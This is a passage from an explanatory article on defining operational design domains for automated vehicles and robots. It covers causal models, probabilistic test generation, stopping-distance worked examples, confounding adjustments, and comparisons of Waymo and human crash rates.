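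A precision above 99% here means the method agreed with an existing ODD, not that 99% of the accepted conditions were safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary shows where operational data are dense rather than which conditions are safe "in a causal or system-level sense". It therefore includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and excludes safe ones that don't. A developer who kept only records of trips without failures would have the same problem as the one who drew an ODD around the lucky neighbourhoods.

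Rabe's doctoral proposal goes in the opposite direction, from an ODD to the data a machine-learning system needs. It treats the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario specifies where the vehicle and other road users can be, how fast they can go and what paths they can take, along with environmental conditions such as a minimum light level of 500 lux. Scenarios for drones also include altitude, which affects what the camera captures. The developer links each scenario to its recorded examples and checks whether any scenario has too few or the whole collection is unbalanced.

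This would show a developer that its dataset had, say, no images of cyclists at dusk, but not how badly dusk affects the detection of cyclists or whether a thousand more images would help. Rabe expects the process to make datasets much smaller without loss of performance, but the planned tests on three public driving datasets (KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes) are still to come.

### How often conditions occur

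Wiesbrock argues that tests of a machine-learning system must also reflect how often each condition occurs. In his example, an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, it is 90.7%. A test set that covers every pair of conditions has the same weakness if it includes rare and common pairs equally often.

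Wiesbrock's solution is a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), which gives each class of situation a probability. An ordinary Bayesian network needs a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. If rainfall depended on season, time of day and temperature, with four levels each, the modeller would have to supply 64 distributions for rainfall alone. With a PEON, the modeller supplies only the overall frequency of each condition and a simple description of how conditions depend on each other, and an algorithm works out the network.

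Suppose, with invented numbers, that it snows 10% of the time and is cold 30% of the time. If the two were independent, there would be snow in warm weather 7% of the time. Adding the rule that it never snows when it is warm leaves only one possible set of joint probabilities:

| | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 10% | 0% |
| No snow | 20% | 70% |

For looser connections, the modeller draws a curve. For example, the temperature T might follow a curve F(t) over the day, peaking around midday. Many joint distributions p(T, t) are compatible with the overall frequencies of temperatures and times, so the algorithm chooses the one that keeps temperatures as close to the curve as possible on average:

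minimise Σ |T − F(t)| × p(T, t)

Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem. The modeller can then add noise, which weakens the dependency without changing the overall frequencies. The result depends on the chosen curve and noise level, and may be quite different from the true joint distribution. Wiesbrock suggests checking the dependencies against recorded data.

The finished network generates test cases at random. For his railway example, it first picks a type of line and then between three and seven sections of track, with gentler curves more likely on high-speed lines. Standard statistics then give the number of tests needed. Let p_0 be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate the developer expects. The number of tests n must satisfy

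n ≥ (z_{1−α} √(p(1 − p)) + z_{1−β} √(p_0(1 − p_0)))² / (p − p_0)²

Here α is the chance of rejecting a system that fails at the expected rate, and β is the chance of accepting one whose failure rate is p_0. The z terms come from the normal distribution and are about 1.645 if both chances are 5%. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 and the developer expects half that rate, the formula requires about 31,500 tests. For a limit of one in a million, which Wiesbrock uses as an example for detecting people on the track, it requires about 31.5 million. That much labelled test data is hard to obtain, so he recommends simulation.

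An acceptable average can hide a poor result for one group. Wiesbrock gives the example of a detector that misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the groups are equally large, the average is about one in 100 million, which could satisfy a requirement set at that level. He would therefore test each group separately. The same applies to rare weather. If freezing rain makes up 0.1% of operating time, only about 32 of 31,500 representative tests will include it.

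There is little evidence so far of how well PEONs work in practice. A German railway research project, AI-LOK, used a rudimentary PEON to generate simulated scenes for prototype tests of an object detector. Wiesbrock gives no failure rates from these tests and plans a thorough trial on a specific AI system next.

His weather model contains some causal knowledge. He includes the season because winter brings both snow and a low sun, so the season is a common cause of the two. But he needs the network only to produce conditions in the right proportions, which a network with its arrows reversed could do equally well. The PEON also describes only the surroundings. It can specify how often the detector should face fog, but not how fog affects the detector, which has to be learned from the tests.

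### Exchange formats and models of behaviour

*Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, a paper from a University of York programme, calls for an explicit account of what the system has to do, where, and how it should do it, and treats the three as tightly coupled. An attribute list mainly covers the "where". The van's limit of 4 mm of rain per hour doesn't specify how rain affects its brakes or cameras, or how the van should respond as rainfall nears the limit.

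However, the lists are mainly for exchanging information. ASAM keeps its core language simple so that non-programmers can use it. A city council deciding whether to admit a shuttle needs to compare the permitted conditions with its streets, and a full model of the brakes could make this harder. ASAM also proposes optional "bindings" to functions written in other languages, such as Python or C. The van's developer could therefore publish the ranges in a shared format and link them to a separate program that calculates the safe speed from rainfall and visibility.

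The binding lets the developer attach such a program, but someone still has to work out how rain affects grip and visibility, and how these affect the van's ability to stop. According to *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, York's structural causal world model would represent such dependencies together with the limits on safe operation, for any kind of autonomous system.

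## How is an operational design domain written as a structural causal model?

To write an ODD in causal form, a developer starts with a safety property, such as being able to stop in time, and works out what affects it. The developer then writes these effects as equations and calculates the conditions in which the property holds. Two research groups have made the main proposals. Maier and colleagues published theirs in 2022 and mainly want better test scenarios. The University of York's group published its structural causal world model (SCWM) in 2026 and wants it to support safety work from hazard analysis to monitoring on the road.

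### An eight-step development cycle

Developers already design and test vehicles with an ODD in mind, but Maier and colleagues knew of no model-based framework for specifying the elements of an ODD and how they interact. They propose doing this with an SCM built from expert knowledge and data.

They don't think data alone are enough. Test drives are unlikely to include rare combinations of conditions. Recordings of human drivers may contain critical situations that don't matter to an automated vehicle, and a new sensor or algorithm can make old recordings obsolete. Experts can fill some of these gaps because they know which conditions affect which others. For example, an engineer knows without a recording that rain reduces grip, but needs measurements to say by how much.

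Maier and colleagues' development cycle has eight steps. The list below uses their example of a sensor system that has to detect an obstacle.

1. Desired insight: the team decides what the model is for, such as finding out when the sensors miss an obstacle.
2. Modelling scope: it identifies the experts and data it needs, and chooses target variables, which are the effects it cares about. Here the target is whether the sensors detect the obstacle.
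3. Knowledge: it teaches the experts the basics of causal modelling, brainstorms a first draft with them and gets access to the data.
4. Topology: it chooses the variables, with their units and ranges, and draws the causal graph. In the example, weather, objects blocking the view and hardware failures all affect detection.
5. Parameterisation: it adds probability distributions and equations, from experts, data or both.
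6. Verification: it checks that the model is consistent with itself and with the data.
7. Validation: it checks that the model is complete and detailed enough for its purpose.
8. Causal model: it either releases the model for use or starts another round.

The team should develop the graph as far as it can before adding numbers, since any change to the arrows means revisiting the numbers. If the team discovers late that rain affects the camera as well as the road, it has to estimate the camera's performance again for each level of rain.

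Verification checks whether the team was right to leave certain arrows out of the graph. If rain affects stopping distance only through friction, then stops in the rain should be no longer than other stops from the same speed on equally slippery roads. If the recorded stops in the rain are longer, the graph may lack an arrow. A model can pass this check and still fail validation. For example, a consistent model of rain and grip would be no use for studying obstacle detection.

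Developers may already have much of the material they need to build the graph. They routinely carry out fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to the combinations of faults that could produce it, and they can reuse the results in the graph. Building the graph can also expose gaps in the ODD specification. Maier and colleagues fit their cycle into the V-model, the standard automotive process that matches each design stage with a testing stage, so a manufacturer wouldn't need to replace its existing process.

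The finished model approximates the ODD, describing how conditions occur together and how they affect the target. Maier and colleagues then search it for combinations of conditions likely to cause trouble, which become candidate test scenarios. Modellers can define variables however they like, but simulators read exchange formats with their own parameters, such as ASAM's OpenSCENARIO, and cannot load a variable called "bad weather". Maier and colleagues therefore recommend including the format's parameters in the model from the start.

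The group later argued for SCMs as a general model format in *Causal Models to Support Scenario-Based Testing of ADAS*, which is about advanced driver assistance systems. It wanted a format that computers can process and people can understand, that is mathematically sound, and that can cope with incomplete data. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) says that Maier and colleagues have also proposed "CausalOps", a framework for managing causal models in industry throughout their life cycle. It also says that the potential of causal modelling in requirements work has not yet been fully explored. The 2022 proposal is an outline, with no results from a real vehicle.

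Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), from Bosch and two German research institutes, have a similar aim. They combine data with expert knowledge for causal reasoning in safety analysis, and evaluated their approach on a perception system for automated driving. This evaluation is closer to a practical test, but it covers one component rather than a vehicle's whole ODD.

### The structural causal world model

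The abstract of *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* defines an SCWM as a formal model, based on SCMs, of the conditions that determine when a system can operate safely. People should be able to interpret the model and verify it with software. The conditions can be environmental, contextual or internal to the system. For the Detroit shuttle, these might include rain, the end of the school day and a dirty camera lens.

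Most attribute lists leave out dirt on the camera lens because it belongs to the vehicle rather than its surroundings. But a clean camera in mist and a dirty one in clear air may both see only 25 metres. A causal model that includes lens dirt can treat the two cases alike, while a list with a visibility limit would exclude only the mist.

The SCWM brings together symbolic constraints, probabilities and causal dependencies. Each has a role that the other two can't fill:

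- A symbolic constraint is an exact rule, such as "the shuttle stops before the crossing". A computer can check whether a given stop obeyed the rule, but the rule contains no information about how likely the shuttle is to obey it tomorrow.
- Probabilities express what the developer doesn't know, such as how much grip a wet street will offer.
- Causal dependencies connect the two by describing how the wet street affects the stop.

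One way to combine them is to use the causal equations to convert uncertainty about grip into uncertainty about the stop, and then calculate the probability that the stop satisfies the rule, as in the bus example below.

The York group hopes the model will help close the semantic gap between what people want from a system and its specification. An engineer could start from "don't hit anyone on the crossing" and follow the arrows back to a requirement on the brakes or the camera. The group also wants to use the model to verify probabilistic guarantees and to monitor the system while it runs.

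Zou gives another reason for wanting a shared model. The perception software, the simulator, the run-time monitor and the safety case may each contain a different interpretation of uncertainty or of the operating limits. For example, if the simulator treats visibility below 100 metres as poor but the monitor reacts only below 50 metres, the tests would provide little evidence of how the vehicle handles the conditions that trigger the monitor. If both took their limits from one model, the developer would have only one definition to correct.

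So far the York group has illustrated the SCWM with examples from automated driving, mainly of analysing hazards and deriving safety requirements. The group does not present a causal model as sufficient by itself. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) propose combining several extensions to conventional safety assurance, and claim only that together these may narrow the gaps.

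### Building an ODD from stopping distance

Consider a driverless bus on a winding country road. The bus is imaginary, and its reaction time, friction values and probabilities are illustrative.

The developer begins by choosing a safety property: the bus must be able to stop within the distance it can see. If S is the length of clear road ahead and d is the stopping distance, the margin is

m = S − d

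and the property holds when m is zero or more. This covers a fallen tree around a bend, but not a cyclist who rides out of a side road. The cyclist would need a separate property.

Next, the developer lists the causes of the margin by working backwards. Stopping distance depends on the bus's speed, the friction between its tyres and the road, and the time it takes to start braking. Friction depends on rain. Clear sight depends on bends in the road, which are on the bus's map. The developer can leave out the causes of the rain because the bus only needs to determine whether the road is wet. Rain, bends and speed can therefore be inputs to the model.

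The causal graph has three branches:

rain → friction → stopping distance → margin

speed → stopping distance

bends → clear sight → margin

Each variable then gets an equation. The bus takes t = 0.5 seconds to start braking, and g is 9.81 m/s².

| Variable | Direct causes | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Friction, μ | Rain, R | μ = f(R, u), where u covers tyre wear, the type of asphalt and so on |
| Clear sight, S | Bends | S = the distance on the map |
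| Stopping distance, d | Speed, v, and friction | d = v·t + v²/(2μg) |
| Margin, m | Clear sight and stopping distance | m = S − d |

The first term in the stopping distance is how far the bus travels before it starts to brake, and the second is how far it travels while braking.

Suppose that the bus is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) with 50 metres of clear sight. On a dry road with a friction of 0.7, it needs

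d = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 0.7 × 9.81) ≈ 39 m

so it has 11 metres to spare and is inside its ODD. On a wet road with a friction of 0.4, it needs about 61 metres. It would hit the tree, so the same speed on the same bend is now outside the ODD.

Setting d equal to S and solving for speed gives the limit:

v_max = μg × (√(t² + 2S/(μg)) − t)

With a friction of 0.4 and 50 metres of clear sight, this is about 17.9 m/s (40 mph).

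However, the bus can detect only that the road is wet, and wet roads vary in friction. The developer therefore replaces the single friction value with a probability distribution. The speeds here and in the next table are rounded down.

| Friction on a wet road | How often it occurs | Highest speed at which the bus stops within 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 21.4 m/s |
| 0.4 | 40% | 17.9 m/s |
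| 0.3 | 9% | 15.7 m/s |
| 0.2 | 1% | 13.0 m/s |

At 17.9 m/s, the bus stops in time if the friction is 0.4 or more, which is true 90% of the time. At 15.7 m/s, it can also stop at a friction of 0.3, which raises its chance of stopping in time to 99%. The developer has to decide what chance is acceptable before the model can give a speed limit.

### The permitted region

The ODD is now the set of contexts in which the safety property holds with at least a chosen probability p:

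ODD = {(r, s, v) : P(m ≥ 0 | rain = r, sight = s, do(speed = v)) ≥ p}

A context here is a combination of rain, clear sight and speed. The bus observes the rain and reads the clear sight from its map, while its software sets the speed, so speed appears inside do(). Friction isn't part of the context because its value isn't available to the bus, so the model averages over the friction values that might occur in that weather.

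For p = 99%, the model gives the speed limits below. They assume that a dry road has a friction coefficient of at least 0.7 in 99.5% of cases, with exceptions such as spilt oil.

| Road surface | 25 m of clear sight | 50 m of clear sight | 100 m of clear sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 15.4 m/s | 22.9 m/s | 33.7 m/s |
| Wet | 10.7 m/s | 15.7 m/s | 22.8 m/s |

The developer chooses the safety property, the equations and the probability, and the limits follow from them, whereas in an ordinary list of ranges the developer chooses the limits directly. The table has a separate limit for each combination of conditions, like the delivery van's rules, but the developer doesn't have to rewrite each limit when the bus changes. If a software update increases the reaction time from 0.5 seconds to 1 second, the developer changes one number in the model, and the limits for 50 metres of clear sight fall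 from 22.9 to 20.2 m/s on dry roads and from 15.7 to 14.4 m/s on wet ones.

The developer can still publish the table without the equations. If a regulator asked why the limit on a wet bend was 15.7 m/s, the developer could cite a friction of 0.3 and the 99% requirement, and the regulator could challenge either.

Unlike a boundary learned from operating records, the region can include conditions missing from them. For example, the developer can calculate a limit for 70 metres of clear sight on a wet road even if no bus has ever driven in those conditions. But the limit's accuracy depends on the equations, which nobody has checked under those conditions.

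Deriving an ODD from risk is not new. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025), which combines ODDs with causal risk analysis, cites an earlier paper on identifying an ODD "through assessed risk". The causal proposals add an explicit model of where the risk comes from.

The choice of p is a safety judgement that can't be derived from the model. A bus that failed one emergency stop in a hundred on wet roads would probably be unacceptable, so a real developer would need a much stricter figure. But requiring certainty wouldn't work either, because if there is any chance of black ice, no useful speed is certain to be safe.

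The region also depends on what the bus can observe. If the bus had a reliable friction sensor, friction would become part of the context. With 50 metres of clear sight on a wet road, a reading of 0.6 would raise the limit from 15.7 to 21.4 m/s, although the road and the brakes were the same. A reading of 0.2 would lower the limit from 15.7 to 13.0 m/s.

So far, only bends have limited the view. Rain can shorten it too, by obscuring the camera, so the developer should add an arrow from rain to clear sight. This makes rain a common cause of both poor grip and poor visibility. To see why this matters, suppose, with simpler numbers, that 10% of rain is heavy and that the bus can't distinguish heavy rain from light. The friction is 0.6 and the camera's range is 50 metres in light rain, falling to 0.3 and 30 metres in heavy rain.

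At 15 m/s, the bus needs 27 metres to stop in light rain and 46 metres in heavy rain. It could cope with poor grip if it saw 50 metres, or with a 30-metre view if the grip were good. Only the combination is dangerous. A developer who knew that each problem occurred in 10% of rain, and assumed that they were independent, would calculate the chance of both as

10% × 10% = 1%

and conclude that 15 m/s meets the 99% requirement. But heavy rain causes both, so they always occur together, and the true figure is 10%. The added arrow moves this speed outside the ODD.

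### Physics and causation

Most of the bus example is ordinary physics. Engineers used the braking formula long before Pearl's theory and could have calculated the speed limits with a spreadsheet. The distribution of friction is statistics. Even the link between poor grip and poor visibility doesn't require a causal model, because an ordinary Bayesian network fitted to records of both would show that they occur together.

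The causal part is the set of claims about how changing one thing would change another. An investigator can use the braking formula to calculate the bus's speed from its skid mark, but painting a longer mark would not change how fast the bus had been going.

The SCM also includes the assumption that the developer can replace one equation without disturbing the others. If the bus gets new tyres, the friction equation changes, but the effect of friction on stopping distance stays the same. This assumption let the developer change the reaction time in one place and recalculate the whole table. Physics supports the assumption here, but it might be wrong elsewhere. For example, a software update that slows reactions by processing more camera images might also let the bus see further, which would change clear sight as well as reaction time.

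Some of the missing arrows are disputable. For example, the graph has no arrow from speed to friction, so in the model, a wet road gives the same grip at 10 m/s and 25 m/s. Tyres actually lose grip at higher speeds on wet roads, and on deep enough water they can lose contact with the road. The table's limit of 22.8 m/s for a wet road with 100 metres of clear sight is therefore probably too high. To correct it, the developer would add the arrow and measure friction at several speeds on a wet track.

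There is also no arrow from the number of passengers to stopping distance. A heavier bus is harder to stop but also presses harder on the road, and in the formula the two effects cancel out. This holds only while the brakes are strong enough to use all the available grip. A full bus with worn brakes might need more distance to stop than the formula predicts.

With so few variables, an experienced engineer might notice these problems without drawing a graph. The case for a causal model is stronger when there are dozens of conditions and no single formula connects them, as when low sun, dirt and rain affect a camera's ability to recognise pedestrians. But the equations are then much harder to get right, because the developer can't look them up in a textbook.

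### A warehouse robot

The York group describes its method as "domain-agnostic", meaning that it should apply to any safety-critical system, but its examples come from driving. A warehouse robot that carries boxes is a simple test of that claim. The numbers are again illustrative.

The safety property is that the robot must come to rest before anyone can reach it. A wet floor reduces friction, and dim lighting shortens the distance at which the robot detects a person. So far the graph looks much like the one for the bus. But the fallen tree stayed where it was, whereas a person may be walking towards the robot, so the model needs another term. If the person walks at speed w, the gap needed is

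gap = v·t + v²/(2μg) + w × (t + v/(μg))

The last term is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes. For example, a robot moves at 2 m/s with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, and a person walks at 1.5 m/s. On a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the gap needed is about 2.6 metres, and the person's movement accounts for nearly half of it. On a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2, the gap needed is about 4.3 metres. If the robot detects people at 5 metres in bright light and 3 metres in dim light, it is safe in every combination except a wet floor in dim light, where it would have to slow to just under 1.4 m/s.

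The developer would add uncertainty and derive the region as before. But the equation for the bus was incomplete for the robot, and there may be other gaps. A robot carrying a tall stack of boxes might have to brake gently to keep them from falling. Beyond a certain point, more grip would then not let it brake any harder, and the graph would need a variable for the height of the stack.

People also complicate the model because their number changes. An SCM has a fixed set of variables, but a warehouse aisle may contain nobody one moment and six people the next. For machines that interact with the physical world, *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* (2024) proves that an SCM can represent a set whose members change while the causal rules stay, in a certain sense, the same over time. A rule for how a person's approach affects the robot would not need rewriting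 each time somebody entered the aisle.

People and robots also react to each other. The robot slows down when someone comes close, and the person steps aside if the robot keeps coming. This creates a loop in the causal graph, and equations with loops may have no solution or more than one. Modellers usually remove the loop by giving each moment its own variables, so that the robot's speed now affects where the person is a second later, but this makes the model larger. The bus model didn't need these extra variables because a tree doesn't react to the bus.

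*Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Cannizzaro, 2025) combines SCMs with probabilistic planning and generative models of the world to improve how robots perceive and reason. This work suggests that causal models can be useful on robots, but it uses them to help the robot choose its actions rather than to define where it may operate.

Some limits on where a robot may operate have nothing to do with physical safety. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that can move through a crowded corridor but is not allowed there at certain hours under hospital policy. The paper treats such rules as part of the ODD. They cannot be derived from stopping distances, so the developer has to add them separately and allow the robot to operate only where it is both safe and permitted.

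## What can a causal model say about risk that driving records alone cannot?

The bus's speed limits came from a braking formula. No formula gives the chance that a car will have to brake hard on an ordinary trip, so a developer would probably estimate it from records of human driving. But human drivers adjust to conditions, and an automated vehicle may adjust differently or not at all. A causal model can sometimes correct for these adjustments, if its assumptions hold.

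### Why rain can look harmless

This example uses invented records of 100,000 trips by human drivers in one city. It rains on 20% of the trips. Drivers go slowly on 90% of rainy trips and 20% of dry ones.

| Conditions | Trips | Hard-braking events | Events per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, slow | 16,000 | 16 | 1 |
| Dry, fast | 64,000 | 256 | 4 |
| Rain, slow | 18,000 | 36 | 2 |
| Rain, fast | 2,000 | 40 | 20 |

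An analyst who compares rainy trips with dry ones, ignoring speed, gets

rain: (36 + 40) / 20,000 = 3.8 per 1,000

dry: (16 + 256) / 80,000 = 3.4 per 1,000

Rain doubles the rate of hard braking on slow trips and multiplies it by five on fast ones. The overall rate is only 12% higher in rain because drivers slow down.

The 12% is the true effect of rain on these drivers, including the benefit of their caution, because nothing in this example affects both the weather and hard braking. But it is a poor guide to how rain would affect a vehicle that keeps driving fast, whose hard-braking rate would rise from 4 to 20.

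Real drivers slow down in heavy rain. *Impact of Rainfall on Driving Speed* (2026) combined rainfall measurements with vehicle speeds on about 1.5 million German road sections over three days with heavy rain in 2019. On multi-lane 130 km/h roads outside towns, the average speed was 112 km/h without rain and more than 30% lower when over 8 litres of rain per square metre fell in five minutes. The 30% figure is uncertain because even 1 litre per square metre in five minutes was rare, and the researchers treat the whole analysis as a description of those three days.

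Crash studies can also reflect drivers' caution. *Rainfall and Road Safety in Texas* compared matched pairs of rainy and dry periods that were otherwise similar. From 2006 to 2021, rain raised the risk of a crash by 38% on average, but the crashes were less severe than in dry weather. Slower driving would explain the lower severity, but so would rain causing mostly minor collisions in heavy traffic. Either way, the 38% increase is for drivers who could slow down, so the increase might be much larger for a vehicle that didn't.

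*The Weather Paradox* (Bellec, Kaman and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that drivers' caution hides the danger of rain. The researchers found almost no correlation between precipitation and severity in 499,315 US accidents, though they measured severity by the delay to traffic rather than the harm to people. They couldn't test their explanation because the data lacked drivers' speeds. The data also contained only accidents, so it can't show whether rain makes an accident more likely.

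### Seeing fast trips and setting the speed

Suppose the developer wants to know how often an automated car would brake hard if it drove fast on every trip. The obvious place to look is the fast trips in the records:

(256 + 40) / 66,000 ≈ 4.5 per 1,000

This is too low. Only 3% of the fast trips took place in rain, because most drivers slowed down, whereas a car that always drove fast would meet rain on 20% of its trips. Rain is a confounder here, since it affects both speed and hard braking:

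rain → speed → hard braking

rain → hard braking

Write z for the weather, x for the speed and y for a hard-braking event. The graph breaks the joint distribution into three factors:

P(z, x, y) = P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z)

When software sets the speed, the middle factor, which describes the drivers' habit of slowing down in the rain, drops out:

P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) × P(y | x, z)

Adding up over the possible kinds of weather gives the adjustment formula:

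P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

For a car that always drives fast, the rate is the dry rate and the rainy rate, each weighted by how common that weather is:

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2 per 1,000

The figure from the fast trips in the records uses the same two rates with different weights:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

0.97 × 4 + 0.03 × 20 ≈ 4.5 per 1,000

The only change is to replace P(z | x), the weather on trips that happened to be fast, with P(z), the weather on all trips. The same calculation for a car that always drives slowly gives 1.2 per 1,000, compared with 1.5 for the slow trips in the records. Driving fast therefore multiplies the rate by six, compared with about three in the raw records.

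A developer could also test this by tossing a coin before each trip to decide whether to drive fast. Rain would then be equally common on fast and slow trips, so a simple comparison between them would be fair. The adjustment formula estimates the result of that experiment without requiring anyone to drive fast in the rain.

It also works for a rule about speed, which is closer to what an ODD contains. If the car drives fast when it is dry and slowly when it rains, its rate is

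0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 per 1,000

This is half the rate of the car that always drives fast. Excluding rain from the ODD would give a slightly higher rate, 4 per 1,000 trips, because the car would drive fast on every remaining trip.

The estimate of 7.2 is uncertain because more than half of it comes from just 40 events on fast trips in the rain. If chance had produced 30 or 50 such events, the estimate would have been 6.2 or 8.2. If nobody had driven fast in the rain, the records would contain no rate for those conditions to use in the formula, however many other trips they covered. The developer would then have to estimate the rate from track tests, simulation or physical calculations.

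### Knowing what to adjust for

This arithmetic does not require a causal graph. Statisticians have long used standardisation, which splits records into groups and reweights them, and standardising by weather gives the same 7.2. An analyst who knows to adjust for rain can also get 7.2 from a Bayesian network fitted to the records, even if its arrows point the wrong way.

The records don't determine which variables the analyst should adjust for, though. Suppose that someone asks about the effect of rain and adjusts for speed, using the same formula. Since 66% of all trips are fast, the result is

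rain: 0.66 × 20 + 0.34 × 2 ≈ 13.9 per 1,000

dry: 0.66 × 4 + 0.34 × 1 ≈ 3.0 per 1,000

After the adjustment for speed, rain makes hard braking more than four times as common, up from the earlier estimate of a 12% increase. The larger figure would be right for a fleet that drove fast on 66% of its trips whatever the weather, but not for the human drivers, because the adjustment removes the part of rain's effect that comes from their slowing down. Whether to adjust for speed depends on the question and on the causal assumption that rain changes speed.

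With three variables, common sense is enough to get this right, since we know that rain affects driving speed and not the reverse, but it gets harder with more variables. *An Integrated Causal Inference Framework for Traffic Safety Modeling* (2026) uses street-view images to study how the appearance of streets affects the number of crashes in each square of a map. It treats one visual feature at a time as the possible cause and adjusts for all the others, along with socioeconomic indicators. If one of those other features is partly a consequence of the feature under study, adjusting for it removes some of the effect, just as adjusting for speed did.

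*teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)* (2026), an exploratory analysis of urban driving recordings, may have a similar problem. For a query about how rain affects traffic density at urban intersections during peak hours, it compared 1,840 rainy stretches of recording with 7,681 clear ones and estimated that rain reduced density by 0.036 (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.047). But it adjusted for the total number of objects as well as the time of day. If those objects include vehicles, the analysis held traffic density nearly constant while trying to measure how rain changes it. The narrow confidence interval would not reflect this problem because it covers only sampling error.

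Researchers can also do careful causal work without a structural causal model. *Geographic determinants of goods vehicle speeding in British cities* first used an ordinary regression, then added methods such as propensity score matching because the regression might be confounded. Propensity score matching compares roads that have a feature with roads that were about equally likely to have it but don't. The researchers also checked how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away their results.

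An SCM can also address counterfactual questions, such as whether rain caused a particular hard stop. The probability of necessity measures how likely this is.

### Moving to another city

Suppose that the developer wants to launch the same car in a second city, where it rains on half of all trips. If the rates for each combination of weather and speed are the same there, only the weights change. Writing P* for probabilities in the new city,

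P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P*(z)

and the car that always drives fast has

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 per 1,000

Local records would not reveal this directly. If drivers in the second city slow down as often as those in the first, the records will contain only about 5.8 events per 1,000 fast trips.

The move instead lowers the rate for the car that slows down in the rain, from 3.6 to 3.0, because a slow trip in the rain is safer than a fast one in the dry. So whether the rainier city is riskier depends on the ODD's speed rule.

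All this assumes that the mechanisms carry over, meaning that a given speed in given weather leads to hard braking equally often in both cities. In the SCM, only the distribution of rain may change. The assumption could fail in several ways:

- The cars might have tyres with less grip in the wet.
- The roads might be smoother. If this raised the rate on fast rainy trips from 20 to 30, the answer would be 17 per 1,000 rather than 12.
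- The rain might be heavier. The Texas study found that crash risk rose more in more intense rain, so a model that records only "rain" or "dry" could miss an important difference between two cities.
- The driver might be different.

The last problem affects the first city too. All four rates come from human drivers, so 7.2 is an estimate of what would happen if those people drove fast on every trip. An automated car might detect a stopped lorry sooner and brake gently, or it might brake hard for a plastic bag. The developer needs the automated car's own rates and could use the human ones only as a starting point. The few people who drive fast in the rain may also be unusual in ways the records don't include, such as being generally reckless.

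A developer can test part of the assumption by starting with slow trips in the new city. If the car brakes hard much more often than it did on slow trips in the first city in the same weather, something other than speed or weather has changed. Similar rates would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that the rates for fast trips carry over.

Real crash rates differ a lot between cities. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared crashes per million miles for driverless Waymo cars and human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. They read Waymo's crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, so that the counts would be comparable with police records.

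| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. City could confound the overall comparison, because the human total reflects where people drive and Waymo's mileage is split differently between cities. The adjustment formula corrects for this by weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there. This changes the result only slightly, lowering the human total to about 3.8 and the difference to about 67%.

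A developer would still be unwise to expect a 67% reduction in a fifth city, when the figure for San Francisco is 35%. To predict the fifth city's result, the developer would need to know why the cities differ. Some of the reasons may have nothing to do with driving. For example, the damage threshold for a police report was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas, which probably raised the human crash rate in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or to other companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing crashes by miles isn't enough, since the comparison also depends on the human benchmark, geography, operating conditions and ODD.

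Another possible confounder is the age of the cars, because Waymo's fleet is newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems, the figures were 86% and 90%, so newer equipment explains little of the difference.

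### Conditions in automated vehicles' crash records

Empty cars complicate comparisons between driverless and human crash records, because a human-driven car always has someone inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, against 66% of human ones. But more than half of the 167 driverless cars had nobody inside. When the driverless car was occupied, 44% of crashes caused an injury, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

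Whether to adjust for occupancy depends on the question, as it did with speed and rain. Automation lets cars travel empty, so putting fewer people at risk is one of its effects. An estimate of injuries across a whole city might therefore include empty cars, though Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could also add traffic and cancel the benefit. To compare how dangerous the crashes are for people inside the cars, an analyst should look at occupied cars. Jang notes that even this comparison isn't quite fair, because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

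The same outcome can also mean different things for automated and human drivers. Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash. In the federal reports, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, even though the automated vehicle was usually standing still when hit. Fleet operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. When Jang counted every tow as a serious crash, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

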